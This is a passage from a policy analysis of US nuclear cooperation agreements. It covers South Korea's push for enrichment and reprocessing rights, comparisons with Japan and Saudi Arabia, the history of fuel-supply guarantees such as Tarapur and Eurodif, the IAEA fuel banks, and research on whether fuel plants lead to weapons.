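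South Korea did immediately get the right to carry out electroreduction as research and to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing, although the plutonium could return only as mixed fuel and with American consent. The obligations also became mutual, so South Korea gained consent rights over some American activities.

The agreement does not prohibit either technology, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* points out, so South Korea could in principle build a plant without American material or equipment. But doing so would break its 1992 pledge and endanger the American cooperation its nuclear industry depends on, so its governments have preferred to ask for American consent.

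The commission met in April 2016, January 2017 and August 2018, then stopped meeting. Orta says it stopped because diplomats were occupied with a dispute over reactor designs between Westinghouse and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned reactor operator. In 2021 South Korea's science ministry reported that the joint study's findings on whether pyroprocessing was feasible were largely inconclusive. Every step on either route needed American agreement, so the United States could refuse by letting the meetings lapse.

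### The comparison with Japan

South Korean officials compare their agreement with Japan's 1987 agreement, which took effect in 1988. Japan is also an American ally without nuclear weapons, but it has advance consent to enrich and reprocess US-linked material at agreed plants. Duyeon Kim (2014), in *Beyond the Politics of the U.S.–South Korea 123 Agreement*, found that many South Koreans saw the refusal as a judgment on their standing as an ally. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had permission too, and the United States was preparing to tolerate some enrichment in Iran. Kim wrote that some advocates in Seoul would have been satisfied if Washington had acknowledged South Korea's right to enrich and reprocess and trusted it not to use that right.

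American officials answered that Japan had been reprocessing since 1977, had a clean record and did not have North Korea on its border. They said it had also accepted expanded controls and onerous transparency rules in exchange. Most of this is fair, but Japan's head start was partly a result of American policy. The United States had made South Korea give up its French plant a year before Japan started up its own, which also used French technology. The two cases differed because Park Chung-hee was interested in a bomb. Still, a rule that permits only what already exists rewards countries for starting early, so it can never satisfy a country that started late.

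Japan has advance consent but lacks a working fuel cycle. Its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, begun in 1993, was still unfinished thirty years later, and Japan has struggled to use the more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium it owns. If South Korea obtained the same consent, it might gain little but status for a long time.

### Fuel, spent fuel and exports

Park Geun-hye, who became president in 2013, reduced South Korea's case to three goals: reliable fuel, a way to manage spent fuel, and competitive reactor exports. American officials accepted that these were her goals but thought South Korea could achieve all three without enrichment or reprocessing.

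The worry about fuel has grown since then. South Korea imports all its enriched uranium, and Orta reports that in 2024 Russia supplied 45 percent of it, Canada 17, Australia 15 and France 7. Canada and Australia have no commercial enrichment plants, so the figures probably count some uranium by where it was mined and some by where it was enriched. In 2026 the war in Iran disrupted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. South Korea imports about 94 percent of its energy, Connery (2026) notes in *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, and he thinks the war has strengthened the country's case for making nuclear fuel.

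The comparison with oil is limited. Reactor fuel is so compact that a utility can keep several years' supply in a warehouse, which nobody can do with oil on that scale. Even if South Korea enriched uranium at home, it would still have to import the uranium.

Scale is less of a problem for South Korea than for the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Three of its reactors run on natural uranium, but the others, roughly 24 gigawatts, need about 3.4 million SWU a year by the rule of thumb used above, enough for a large commercial plant. The French company Orano expected to pay about €1.7 billion to add 2.5 million SWU a year to an existing plant with proven centrifuges. South Korea would have to develop its own centrifuges or find a supplier willing to install black-box ones, and would surely pay more. Even so, enrichment is such a small part of the price of nuclear electricity that the country could afford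 it.

A better objection is that a South Korean plant would probably supply little fuel before the late 2030s, after any gap Russia leaves has opened. KHNP has already signed a ten-year contract to buy fuel from Centrus, an American company with a plant in Ohio, and is exploring an investment in Centrus's expansion with the trading company POSCO International. An American official said in Seoul in October 2026 that the United States had put about $3 billion into enrichment, partly so that reactors sold abroad would have fuel (Park 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). Much of the new American capacity does not exist yet, and American utilities will want it too once they can no longer buy from Russia. A share in an American plant would still probably help South Korea sooner than a plant of its own, but it would leave Washington in control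 of the supply.

Spent fuel is the more pressing problem. South Korean plants held about 19,110 tonnes of it in 2024, and KHNP has told the National Assembly that storage at Kori and Hanbit, two of its oldest plants, will be full by the early 2030s. Advocates of pyroprocessing say it would shrink the volume that needs storing.

Reprocessing could not ease South Korea's spent fuel storage problem in time, and it would not remove the need for a permanent repository. A plant that handled 100 tonnes a year would take 191 years to work through the present stock, without counting new fuel. If the fuel were about 1 percent plutonium, the plant would also recover about a tonne of plutonium a year, enough for 125 bombs if purified. Dry storage, in sealed casks above ground, is available much sooner. KHNP has chosen two companies to design a cask system and hopes for regulatory approval by 2027. A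 law passed in February 2025 sets deadlines of 2050 for interim storage and 2060 for permanent disposal. Local opposition to storage sites has been a serious obstacle, but a reprocessing plant would need a site too.

The US position on spent fuel has shifted in a way that helps South Korea. The US government now supports research on recycling it, and the American company Oklo plans a $1.68 billion recycling plant in Tennessee. US officials can still argue that the United States already has nuclear weapons and South Korea does not, but it is now harder for them to argue that recycling makes no sense.

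The export argument for enrichment is that buyers want a reactor and its fuel in one package, as Russia offers. Davenport reports Seoul's claim that American companies working with South Korean ones would also benefit. But South Korea won the Barakah contract and a more recent one in the Czech Republic without any enrichment. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) describes a $120 billion framework under which two reactors of South Korean design would be built in the United States. The main obstacle to exports in recent years was a dispute with Westinghouse over who owned the design, which the companies have settled. Enrichment might win South Korea some customers that now prefer Russia, but nobody has named a sale that it lost because it lacked enrichment.

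### The weapons question

Kim and Hibbs wrote in 2015 that Washington worried about setting a precedent, because letting Seoul enrich and reprocess would make it harder to refuse others. They said it was not worried about South Korea making nuclear weapons, but that is less clearly true now. President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested in 2023 that South Korea might need its own weapons to deter the North. In polls by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, around 70 percent or more of South Koreans have favoured having nuclear weapons in most recent years. In December 2024, after Yoon briefly imposed martial law, the US Energy Department designated South Korea a "sensitive country", a label for states that pose a proliferation risk.

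Polls showing support for a bomb do not mean that South Korea is close to building one. Support falls when pollsters mention sanctions or the departure of American troops, and Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, has called the idea irresponsible. South Korea also depends on trade and imported uranium, so leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would hurt it badly.

But an enrichment plant would outlast any president's term. One sized for South Korea's reactors could enrich enough uranium for more than 600 bombs a year, so a hundredth of its capacity would be enough for six a year. South Korea already has missiles that could carry a warhead. The United States could demand its material and equipment back, but Davenport notes that this would be hard to enforce and might come too late.

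The campaign for fuel rights and the support for nuclear weapons also draw on some of the same doubts about American protection. Connery writes that South Korea, facing a better-armed North and a seemingly less supportive US military, has sought more self-reliance in both technology and defence. That makes it hard for Seoul to convince outsiders that enrichment is only about electricity. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, warned in June 2026 that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee (2026), *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

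### The fact sheet and its hedges

Trump met Lee in Gyeongju, South Korea, on October 29, 2025, and the White House published a joint fact sheet on November 13. In it, the United States backs "the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, provided this is consistent "with the bilateral 123 agreement and subject to U.S. legal requirements".

Many in Seoul read this as an endorsement, and it went further than any earlier American statement. But the United States promised only to support a process, and gave no date, site or plant size. The reference to the 123 agreement keeps consent rights and the 20 percent ceiling in place unless the two governments change them. The legal requirements include findings by American officials before they approve reprocessing, and a review by Congress of any amended agreement. The document appeared more than two weeks after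 the summit, and Connery suggests that the two sides may have struggled to settle what they had agreed.

The United States and South Korea may still disagree about whether to amend their 2015 agreement. It already allows the United States to approve enrichment through the commission, and American officials could say that nothing more is needed. Lee's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, said the day after the fact sheet appeared that the two sides would need consultations "to adjust our existing agreement". Advance consent on the Japanese model would almost certainly require an amendment.

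In the fact sheet, the United States also gave approval for South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines, which need a separate agreement. The 2015 agreement forbids using anything transferred under it "for any military purpose", including as submarine fuel enriched to less than 20 percent, which the South Korean navy plans to use. South Korea would also have to arrange with the IAEA how inspectors could verify that submarine fuel had not gone into a weapon, since the fuel would be out of their reach for long periods. The government told a parliamentary hearing in November 2026 that it was seeking a separate agreement on military use, according to Song Ji-won of the Korean newspaper Financial News.

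### The Saudi precedent

By January 2026 Lee's government had a task force from several ministries working on enrichment and reprocessing. On January 30 four Democratic senators, including Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, who later led the opposition to the Saudi deal, wrote to Trump with concerns about his support for South Korea's plans. Formal talks opened in Seoul on June 2, led by Allison Hooker of the State Department and Park Yoon-joo, South Korea's first vice foreign minister. The two sides agreed to set milestones and review progress during the year.

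Seven weeks later the United States signed the Saudi agreement, which leaves room for enrichment. *The Korea Times* argued in an editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), that there was "no credible reason" to consider Saudi Arabia for enrichment while still restricting a treaty ally with a stronger record. The editorial also reported that South Korea wanted authority comparable to Japan's. South Korean officials were more careful and spoke of "indirect" implications.

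On paper the three countries' terms compare like this:

| | Japan | South Korea | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in force | 1988 | 2015 | Not yet, signed 2026 |
| Additional Protocol in force | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enriching US-linked uranium | Advance consent | Only by an option both governments accept, through the commission | Only by written agreement, after a two-year joint study |
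| Ceiling | 20% | 20% | 5%, perhaps 20% later |

The double standard is clearest on inspections. On enrichment, the Saudi text offers roughly the arrangement South Korea has had since 2015, a joint examination followed by an American decision. Riyadh also got a deadline for its study and the prospect of an American-built plant. But South Korea's experience is a warning to the Saudis, because its study ended without a result and its commission stopped meeting.

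The Saudi agreement does more damage to the American case for refusing Seoul. Officials used to say that they allowed enrichment only where it already existed, and that an exception for one partner would encourage others to seek the same. Washington has now proposed such an exception for a country with no power reactors, whose crown prince has threatened to build a bomb if Iran does. Connery adds that if Congress lets the agreement through without major changes, Seoul can argue that congressional resistance is no longer a decisive obstacle to carefully limited South Korean enrichment. Ellen Kim's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* (2026) also treats the deal as a test for South Korea, but notes that its future became uncertain a day after the signing, when Trump attached his condition about Israel. If he also stands by his statement that the Saudis will not enrich, the precedent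 will help Seoul much less.

### Talks at a standstill

No meeting at the same level has followed the one in June. The two sides had planned another round for July but did not schedule it, as American officials dealt with the Middle East, and Foreign Minister Cho Hyun pressed Secretary of State Marco Rubio to speed up the talks (IANS's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (2026)). By then Yoo Shin-mo, a diplomatic correspondent for the South Korean news agency Newspim, was reporting that progress on enrichment and reprocessing was far slower than expected.

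Money is one reason. The fact sheet covered nuclear cooperation alongside tariff concessions and $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States. The commitments are not legally conditional on one another, but Lee's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in the investment projects held up the security talks, which had effectively stalled since early June (Ji, 2026, *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*). In September Kim Seon-min of the Korean news site Newsway reported that the investment talks were themselves stuck, partly over which country's reactor design to use and partly over a pyroprocessing project that the American side wanted to tie to the investment. A dispute over the American-listed online retailer Coupang added to the tension.

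In June, South Korea's association of reactor exporters, which the industry ministry supports, hired the Washington lobbying firm BGR on a one-month contract worth $165,000, Kim Tae-wook reported in the newspaper Segye Ilbo.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms has made the politics harder. Cho Hyun-dong, a former ambassador to Washington, expects stronger congressional oversight to slow the fact sheet's implementation (Park 2026, *S. Korea must engage separately with Democratic Congress, Republican administration*). Yi (2026) notes in *Korea reassesses trade, security ties after Democrats sweep US Congress* that a revised 123 agreement could need support from Congress as well as the administration. South Korean lawmakers from both main parties plan to visit Washington after their session ends in December to win over leading Democrats.

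On December 4, Ambassador Kang Kyung-wha said that Washington seemed to expect South Korea's new national security leadership to renew momentum (Park 2026, *Kim-Trump talks remain possible, top envoy to US says*). No date for another round of talks was public. In the early 2010s, an expiring agreement forced both governments to settle. The current agreement runs until 2035, or 2040 if they extend it, so the United States is under no such pressure now.

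## Fuel guarantees: what a state gets for not enriching

A state that gives up enrichment has to buy fuel for as long as its reactors run, which may be sixty years. In return it gets a supplier's promise, but the supplier's government may change its policy or its laws in that time. Even the UAE, which renounced enrichment most firmly, got only an American promise to "endeavor" to keep it supplied with fuel. Governments that distrust such promises usually point to the 1970s, when the United States stopped taking new orders for enrichment and then held back fuel it had promised to India. Iran paid in the same decade for a share of a French enrichment plant but never received any uranium from it.

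### The order book closes

In the early 1970s the United States was the only country enriching uranium for others on a large scale. The Atomic Energy Commission did the work in three plants it had built to enrich uranium for weapons. American cooperation agreements promised foreign customers "equitable access" to these plants, and officials had told Congress and foreign governments that this meant first come, first served.

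In 1973 the commission began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery. Those who wanted deliveries to start between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until June 30, 1974, to sign. After the oil crisis began, utilities hurried to order reactors. By the deadline, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, the commission had contracts to fuel 273,000 megawatts of reactors and requests for another 91,000. Even if it ran its plants differently and used more natural uranium, it could fuel only 320,000 megawatts, leaving it short by the equivalent of 44 large reactors.

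The commission suspended new contracts in June but made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel. In August it gave ordinary contracts to all 15 American applicants and 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators approved plutonium recycling. After that it took no more long-term orders, as an official later told the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

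Nixon assured the 45 customers that the United States would supply them in any event, and resigned three days later. No private company had committed to building the extra plant this would have required. Utilities later cancelled so many reactors that the shortage never happened, but buyers in 1974 could not have known that.

Some of them were already looking elsewhere. Urenco, owned by British, Dutch and German interests, and the French-led Eurodif were planning plants before the order book closed, so the closure did not create Europe's enrichment industry. But the GAO warned that the closure might drive more customers to build their own plants or buy from the Soviet Union, and that the United States would then lose influence over non-proliferation. Brazil, which had also been in the queue, signed an agreement with West Germany in June 1975 for eight reactors and the technology for the whole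 fuel cycle (Bandarra 2021, *From Bonn with love*). Brazil wanted more than secure fuel. Gall (1976) wrote that the deal would eventually enable it to export nuclear fuel and equipment. The German enrichment process never worked commercially, and Brazil now uses centrifuges that its navy developed.

### Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium for the Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, for thirty years. India agreed to use only American fuel there and to accept safeguards on it.

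India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made American nuclear exports to states without recognised nuclear weapons status depend on inspection of all their nuclear sites. India refused, arguing that the law could not alter an agreement made in 1963. Its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, described what followed in a parliamentary debate, the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). Shipments came later and later. In June 1980 President Carter overruled the NRC to approve two, but by April 1981 only one had arrived. American officials then told an Indian delegation that their laws left no hope of further supplies and suggested ending the agreement amicably.

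Cutting India off also threatened American controls. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told Congress in 1980 that India would probably then consider itself free of its obligations and might reprocess the American fuel it already had, according to a press report that a member read out in the same debate.

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as supplier under the 1963 terms. The talks ran into difficulty over whether safeguards would continue after 1993, according to *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), a record of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house. French fuel arrived in May 1983. The India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium* reported that when the thirty-year term ended, France said it might continue supplying fuel only if India joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India later bought fuel from China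 and Russia. Tarapur never closed for lack of fuel, although one member of parliament said in 1982 that it was running at 40 to 50 percent of capacity.

The United States had a case for suspending fuel deliveries to India. *Tarapur*, a legal brief by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued that India was itself in breach and that Washington could withhold fuel until India promised to perform its obligations. The 1978 law also would not have stopped fuel for a country like the UAE, which accepts inspection of all its nuclear sites. But other customers worried that Congress could rewrite the terms of an existing agreement. NRC staff reported in 1979 that Europeans saw American policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and were likely to rely less on the United States. After its own experience, India secured American support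 for a fuel reserve in its 2007 agreement with the United States, to guard against interruptions over the lifetime of its reactors.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

Eurodif offered a different kind of assurance, part-ownership. Belgium, Iran, Italy and Spain helped pay for an enrichment plant in France, and France ran it and kept the technology. In 1974 the Shah lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion, which entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the output. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* puts the plant's output at 8 million SWU a year, so Iran's share would have fuelled nearly six 1,000-megawatt reactors. Iran had some reason to want a second source, because in the summer of 1974 it had asked the United States for fuel for eight reactors and received ordinary contracts for only two.

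Iran paid another $180 million in 1977. After the 1979 revolution the new government, which at first did not want nuclear power, cancelled the contract and stopped paying. A long legal dispute ended in 1991, when Iran got its loan back with interest, $1.6 billion in all, and kept an indirect stake in the company. By then Iran wanted the fuel, but France said the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that under the settlement Iran had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium". Under UN sanctions, Iran could not collect its dividends.

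Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. It is weaker proof than they suggest, because Iran cancelled first and got its money back. Iran also began working on centrifuges in the mid-1980s, several years before France refused to deliver. But the case shows that a shareholder can't be sure of getting a plant's uranium when another government controls the exports. Iranian officials could cite this history when Russia proposed in the mid-2000s that Iran give up enrichment at home and take part in a joint venture in Russia.

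### The market and the fuel banks

Most buyers now protect themselves by using several suppliers. American utilities bought 13 million SWU in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). Russia supplied 26 percent, American plants 23, France 18, Britain 14 and the Netherlands 8. The average price was $108.70 per SWU, so enrichment for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor cost about $15 million a year. At the end of the year, the utilities also owned 118 million pounds of uranium, nearly three times what they had loaded into their reactors that year, though much of this stock still needed enriching.

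A state that can't buy fuel on the market can turn to two reserves, which the IAEA oversees. The agency owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metals plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Donors including the United States, the European Union and the UAE pledged $150 million to set up this reserve and run it until 2036, according to the IAEA. Russia keeps another 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, in a reserve that it funded itself and stocked in 2010.

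World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* says the Angarsk stock is equivalent to two full cores for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or six reloads. The other figures below are based on that ratio, applied to the Kazakh bank, and on the 24.3 tonnes that such a reactor needs for a year at full power.

| | IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | Russian reserve, Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes |
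| Full cores, 1,000-megawatt reactor | 1.5 | 2 |
| Reloads | 4.5 | 6 |
| Would run one such reactor for | 3.7 years | 4.9 years |
| Would run the UAE's four reactors for | 8 months | 11 months |
| Would run South Korea's enriched-uranium reactors for | 8 weeks | 11 weeks |

To draw on the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, a state must show that exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a power plant and that it cannot get fuel anywhere else. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency's latest report must have found that the state diverted no declared material, and no safeguards issue concerning the state may be before the agency's board. The director general decides whether a request qualifies. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking, and may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or re-export it without the agency's consent. The Angarsk reserve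 is meant for states that cannot buy on the open market for political reasons, according to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*, and they would pay the spot price.

### Why no state has used them

No state is publicly known to have drawn on either reserve. The Kazakh plant's operator told reporters it had received no request since the bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. When the Angarsk reserve opened, World Nuclear News reported that its use was thought very unlikely.

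Like insurance, a fuel reserve can be worth having even if it is never used, and a supplier may be slower to cut off a customer that has another source of fuel. But the reserves insure against a rare event, a political cut-off of a state with a clean record. The Kazakh bank would not have helped in any of the 1970s cases. India had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, and Iran would be ineligible because of its open safeguards issues. The customers with conditional contracts in 1974 needed fuel for dozens of reactors, and the bank holds enough for one.

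The banks also hold uranium hexafluoride, but a reactor needs fuel assemblies made to its own design. A state in a dispute with its supplier would still need a company to make them and a government willing to license the work. Getting the uranium out could also be difficult, since Angarsk is in Russia and Kazakhstan is landlocked, with Russia and China as its largest neighbours. The Arms Control Association (2015) reported that IAEA officials had always thought the bank's uranium must be free of any supplier state's consent rights for the assurance to be credible.

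Above all, a state does not have to give up enrichment to use the reserves. The IAEA says its bank in Kazakhstan does not affect members' rights to build their own fuel plants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that helped fund that bank, says the same of the terms for the Angarsk reserve. Many developing countries would not have accepted the banks otherwise. A state that enriches uranium therefore has the same access as one that has renounced enrichment, so the banks give states no reason to renounce it.

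Russia also offered foreign governments shares in an enrichment centre at Angarsk as an alternative to building their own plants. By 2015 Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia had joined, according to Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015). Russia has since invaded Ukraine, and Ukraine has stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel.

### Fuel for the life of the reactor

Lifetime supply contracts have attracted more customers than the fuel banks, because they can spare reactor owners most of the trouble of storing waste, a problem all of them have. Russia sells reactors with fuel for as long as they run, and in some cases takes the spent fuel back. It supplies Iran's Bushehr reactor on those terms, and it signed a similar agreement with Bangladesh in 2017. Other governments like Russia taking back the spent fuel because the plutonium in it leaves the customer's country.

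Few other suppliers can match this. The UAE has American consent to send spent fuel to France for reprocessing, but French law requires the resulting waste to go back to the customer. The United States has not opened a repository for its own spent power-reactor fuel, which would be an obstacle to any offer to take fuel from other countries.

The drawback is dependence on one seller for decades. European Union countries with Russian-designed reactors have spent years getting out of their dependence on Russian fuel. By the end of 2025, all of their operators had contracts with non-Russian suppliers, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* (2026). That suggests a customer can replace even a supplier that once had a near-monopoly, provided it has a few years and enough fuel in stock to last until the new supply arrives.

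### After the ban on Russian uranium

The American ban on Russian uranium is straining the market. The Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act, which President Biden signed in May 2024, lets the Energy Department grant waivers only until the start of 2028. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting uranium sales to the United States.

Yet American dependence on Russian enrichment has grown. Utilities bought 3.28 million SWU from Russia in 2025, enough for about 23 large reactors. That was almost 26 percent of their purchases, up from 17 percent a decade earlier, according to nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026), which reposted a Bloomberg report. The share was 20 percent in 2024, and it rose partly because total purchases fell, from 15.2 million SWU to 12.7 million according to S&P Global. The quantity bought from Russia rose by perhaps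 8 percent.

The average price rose 11 percent in 2025, but only to slightly above the 2023 figure of $106.97. Utilities signed many of these contracts years ago, so a shortage will take time to affect the average. If the waivers end on time, American buyers will need to replace more than 3 million SWU a year, largely from the same European plants that supply other buyers. Orano's expansion in France would not cover all of that.

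For a country with a few reactors, a stockpile is quicker to set up than a national enrichment plant, which would probably open too late for the years when supply is tightest. At the average prices American utilities paid in 2025, a year's enriched uranium for a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs about $50 million before conversion and fabrication. Three years' supply for the UAE's four reactors would tie up nearly $900 million, but the uranium would stay usable, and nobody could turn it into a bomb without centrifuges.

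The squeeze does strengthen the case for enrichment in a country like South Korea, which has enough reactors to keep a commercial plant busy and would struggle to replace its Russian supply quickly. If it bought a share of a foreign plant instead, then after Eurodif it would also want a contract for the uranium and a treaty limiting the host government's power to stop exports.

The political effect may be larger than the commercial one. The United States is spending billions of dollars on domestic enrichment because it does not want to depend on a rival for fuel, which makes it harder to tell other governments that they can rely on the market. American officials can reply that they want to end dependence only on Russia and still expect to buy from Britain, France and the Netherlands. A government that trusts its suppliers that much can do without its own plant. A state offered access to another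 country's AI models in place of its own would have to make the same judgment about its supplier.

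## When states accept renunciation, and whether to insist on it

Only the UAE and Taiwan have made a binding promise to the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Neither had an enrichment or reprocessing plant to give up, and both had strong reasons to want American approval. Jordan and Saudi Arabia also had no such plants and relied on Washington, yet they refused, so these two conditions don't fully explain who accepts.

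### The cases compared

| | Nuclear industry at the time | Other reactor suppliers | Reliance on Washington | Threatening neighbour | Binding promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2009 | None | South Korea, but its design needed US export approvals | Arms and protection | Iran, enriching | Yes |
| Taiwan, 2013 | Reactors, no fuel plants | None in practice | Arms, reactors and all its fuel | China, nuclear-armed | Yes |
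| Vietnam, 2014 | None | Russia, Japan and others | Some help at sea | China, nuclear-armed | No, a political commitment |
| South Korea, 2015 | Large, exports reactors | Builds its own | Alliance and US troops | North Korea, nuclear-armed | No, and Washington did not ask |
| Jordan, no agreement | None | Russia, South Korea | Aid and military support | No close equivalent | No |
| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | One unfuelled research reactor | Russia, China, France, South Korea | Arms and protection | Iran, enriching until the recent wars | No |

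Domestic politics also differed between the states that accepted and those that refused. In the UAE, a few rulers made the decision. Taiwan had no popular campaign for a right to enrich, and large crowds marched against nuclear power there in 2013. The governments that refused had taken public positions that were awkward to abandon. Jordan's nuclear chief had objected on principle to extra restrictions, the Saudi energy minister wanted the whole fuel cycle, and successive South Korean governments had asked for the same terms as Japan.

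The United States offered little in return for the promise itself. The UAE got advance consent to send spent fuel to Europe and the right to talks if a neighbour got better terms. Taiwan mostly kept the trade it already had. We don't know whether a much larger offer would have persuaded Jordan, because there is no public record of one.

Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, studied American efforts to dissuade Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making nuclear fuel in the 1970s and found a rule that fits the later cases better. Governments are most likely to forgo fuel plants when they consider their relationship with Washington vital and believe that fuel-making would endanger it. Jordan kept receiving American aid after it refused to renounce enrichment. The Saudis watched two administrations look for a compromise, so they had little reason to think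 that refusing would do them much harm. Taiwan, by contrast, stood to lose all its nuclear trade. The rule's weakness is that outsiders mostly have to infer a government's beliefs from its later actions.

The 1970s cases are a harder test, because some of these governments had more to give up. South Korea dropped its French reprocessing plant under American pressure, and Taiwan also gave in. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) reports that most officials at a 1977 meeting in Taiwan said they had to accept the American demands. Nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

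Iran was less dependent. In 1976 the Shah's negotiators turned down a draft that let Iran reprocess American fuel in some circumstances. They became more flexible in 1977, after President Carter took office promising a tougher line, but the revolution came before the two sides reached an agreement. Brazil went ahead with its German deal. Pakistan faced American sanctions, which Washington later waived because it wanted Pakistan's help on other matters. Cleary blames this kind of inconsistency for much of America's poor record.

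Sweden never made a promise, but cheap fuel had a similar effect. In the 1950s Swedish planners wanted reactors that could produce both electricity and plutonium for weapons. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low, partly to draw countries towards reactors less suited to making bombs. By 1963 Swedish officials had decided that these reactors made more financial sense. The American fuel also came with inspections. Miller considers this a significant reason, though not the only one, why Sweden never built a bomb.

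States have forgone fuel-making when they had little to lose by it or when Washington credibly threatened something they needed. Six cases can't support much more than that, because six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways and the table covers six combinations at most. Both acceptances came under the Obama administration, one from a government that had already chosen the policy and the other from one that could hardly refuse. Washington also pressed some governments harder than others.

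Research on nuclear weapons programmes gives some wider support for the role of dependence. Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller reports that nearly a dozen states started such programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since. He found that the more a state depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. But his research is about weapons, and a state can give up the bomb and still want centrifuges, as South Korea's government says it does.

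### Do fuel plants lead to bombs?

The case for insisting on the gold standard everywhere begins with how much enrichment work a plant can do. Squassoni (2026) notes in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead* that the only American-designed centrifuges now running in the United States do 350 SWU a year each, compared with 8 to 10 for the Iranian machines that most worry American officials. A bomb takes about 5,400 SWU, so 16 of the American machines could do the work in a year, while Iran would need at least 540 of its own.

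Opponents of a universal standard reply that a government determined to build a bomb would avoid using an inspected plant. Miller cites Scott Kemp's finding that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

This is true, but a declared plant makes a secret one easier to build and to hide. It trains staff and gives a government a reason to import materials. Squassoni thinks a Saudi plant would mask signs of secret work, perhaps done with help from Pakistan or China. India, Pakistan and South Africa used their power programmes to justify fuel plants that later supplied material for weapons.

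Statistical research has mostly examined a different question, whether civilian nuclear trade in general leads to bombs. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. He concluded that suppliers should reconsider how much help they give.

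Miller counted reactors instead of agreements. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements on nuclear power but never begun to build a power reactor. Using data on every country in each year from 1954 to 2000, Miller compared the chance of starting a weapons programme with and without nuclear power:

| | With nuclear power | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programme begun, per year (reactor operating) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
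| Weapons programme begun, per year (reactor operating or under construction) | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The first two rows point in opposite directions because they rest on very few events. The percentages imply about 15 starts in nearly 6,200 country-years, only one of them, Argentina's, in a country with a working power reactor. Miller then ran nine models, most controlling for wealth, industry or security threats. Seven gave a negative effect for nuclear power, but none of the nine effects was distinguishable from zero. In one model, nuclear power raised the odds by 40 percent, while industrial capacity raised them about sevenfold. The data are too thin to exclude a moderate effect of nuclear power, as Miller partly concedes, but they count against a large one.

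His explanation is that reactors expose a government to outside pressure. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 percent of the time if the country had a power reactor built or under way, and 52 percent if it did not. Analysts were not much more accurate overall about countries with reactors, because they overestimated those programmes far more often. The United States also imposed sanctions on weapons-seeking countries in 29 percent of the years when they had nuclear power and 9 percent of the years when they did not. The assessments may be unrepresentative, since officials choose what to declassify.

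Neither study tests the gold standard, which did not exist until nine years after their data end. But Miller's explanation is still relevant because it depends on countries importing their fuel. A government that runs reactors on foreign fuel can lose its electricity if suppliers catch it building a bomb. That threat is much weaker if the government enriches its own uranium. So Miller's findings support selling reactors but give little support for helping the buyer enrich.

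### Exceptions and equal rights

Supporters also argue that each exception leads to another, as South Korea's appeals to Japan's terms suggest. Squassoni asks why Turkey or the UAE should not be next if being a good ally is enough.

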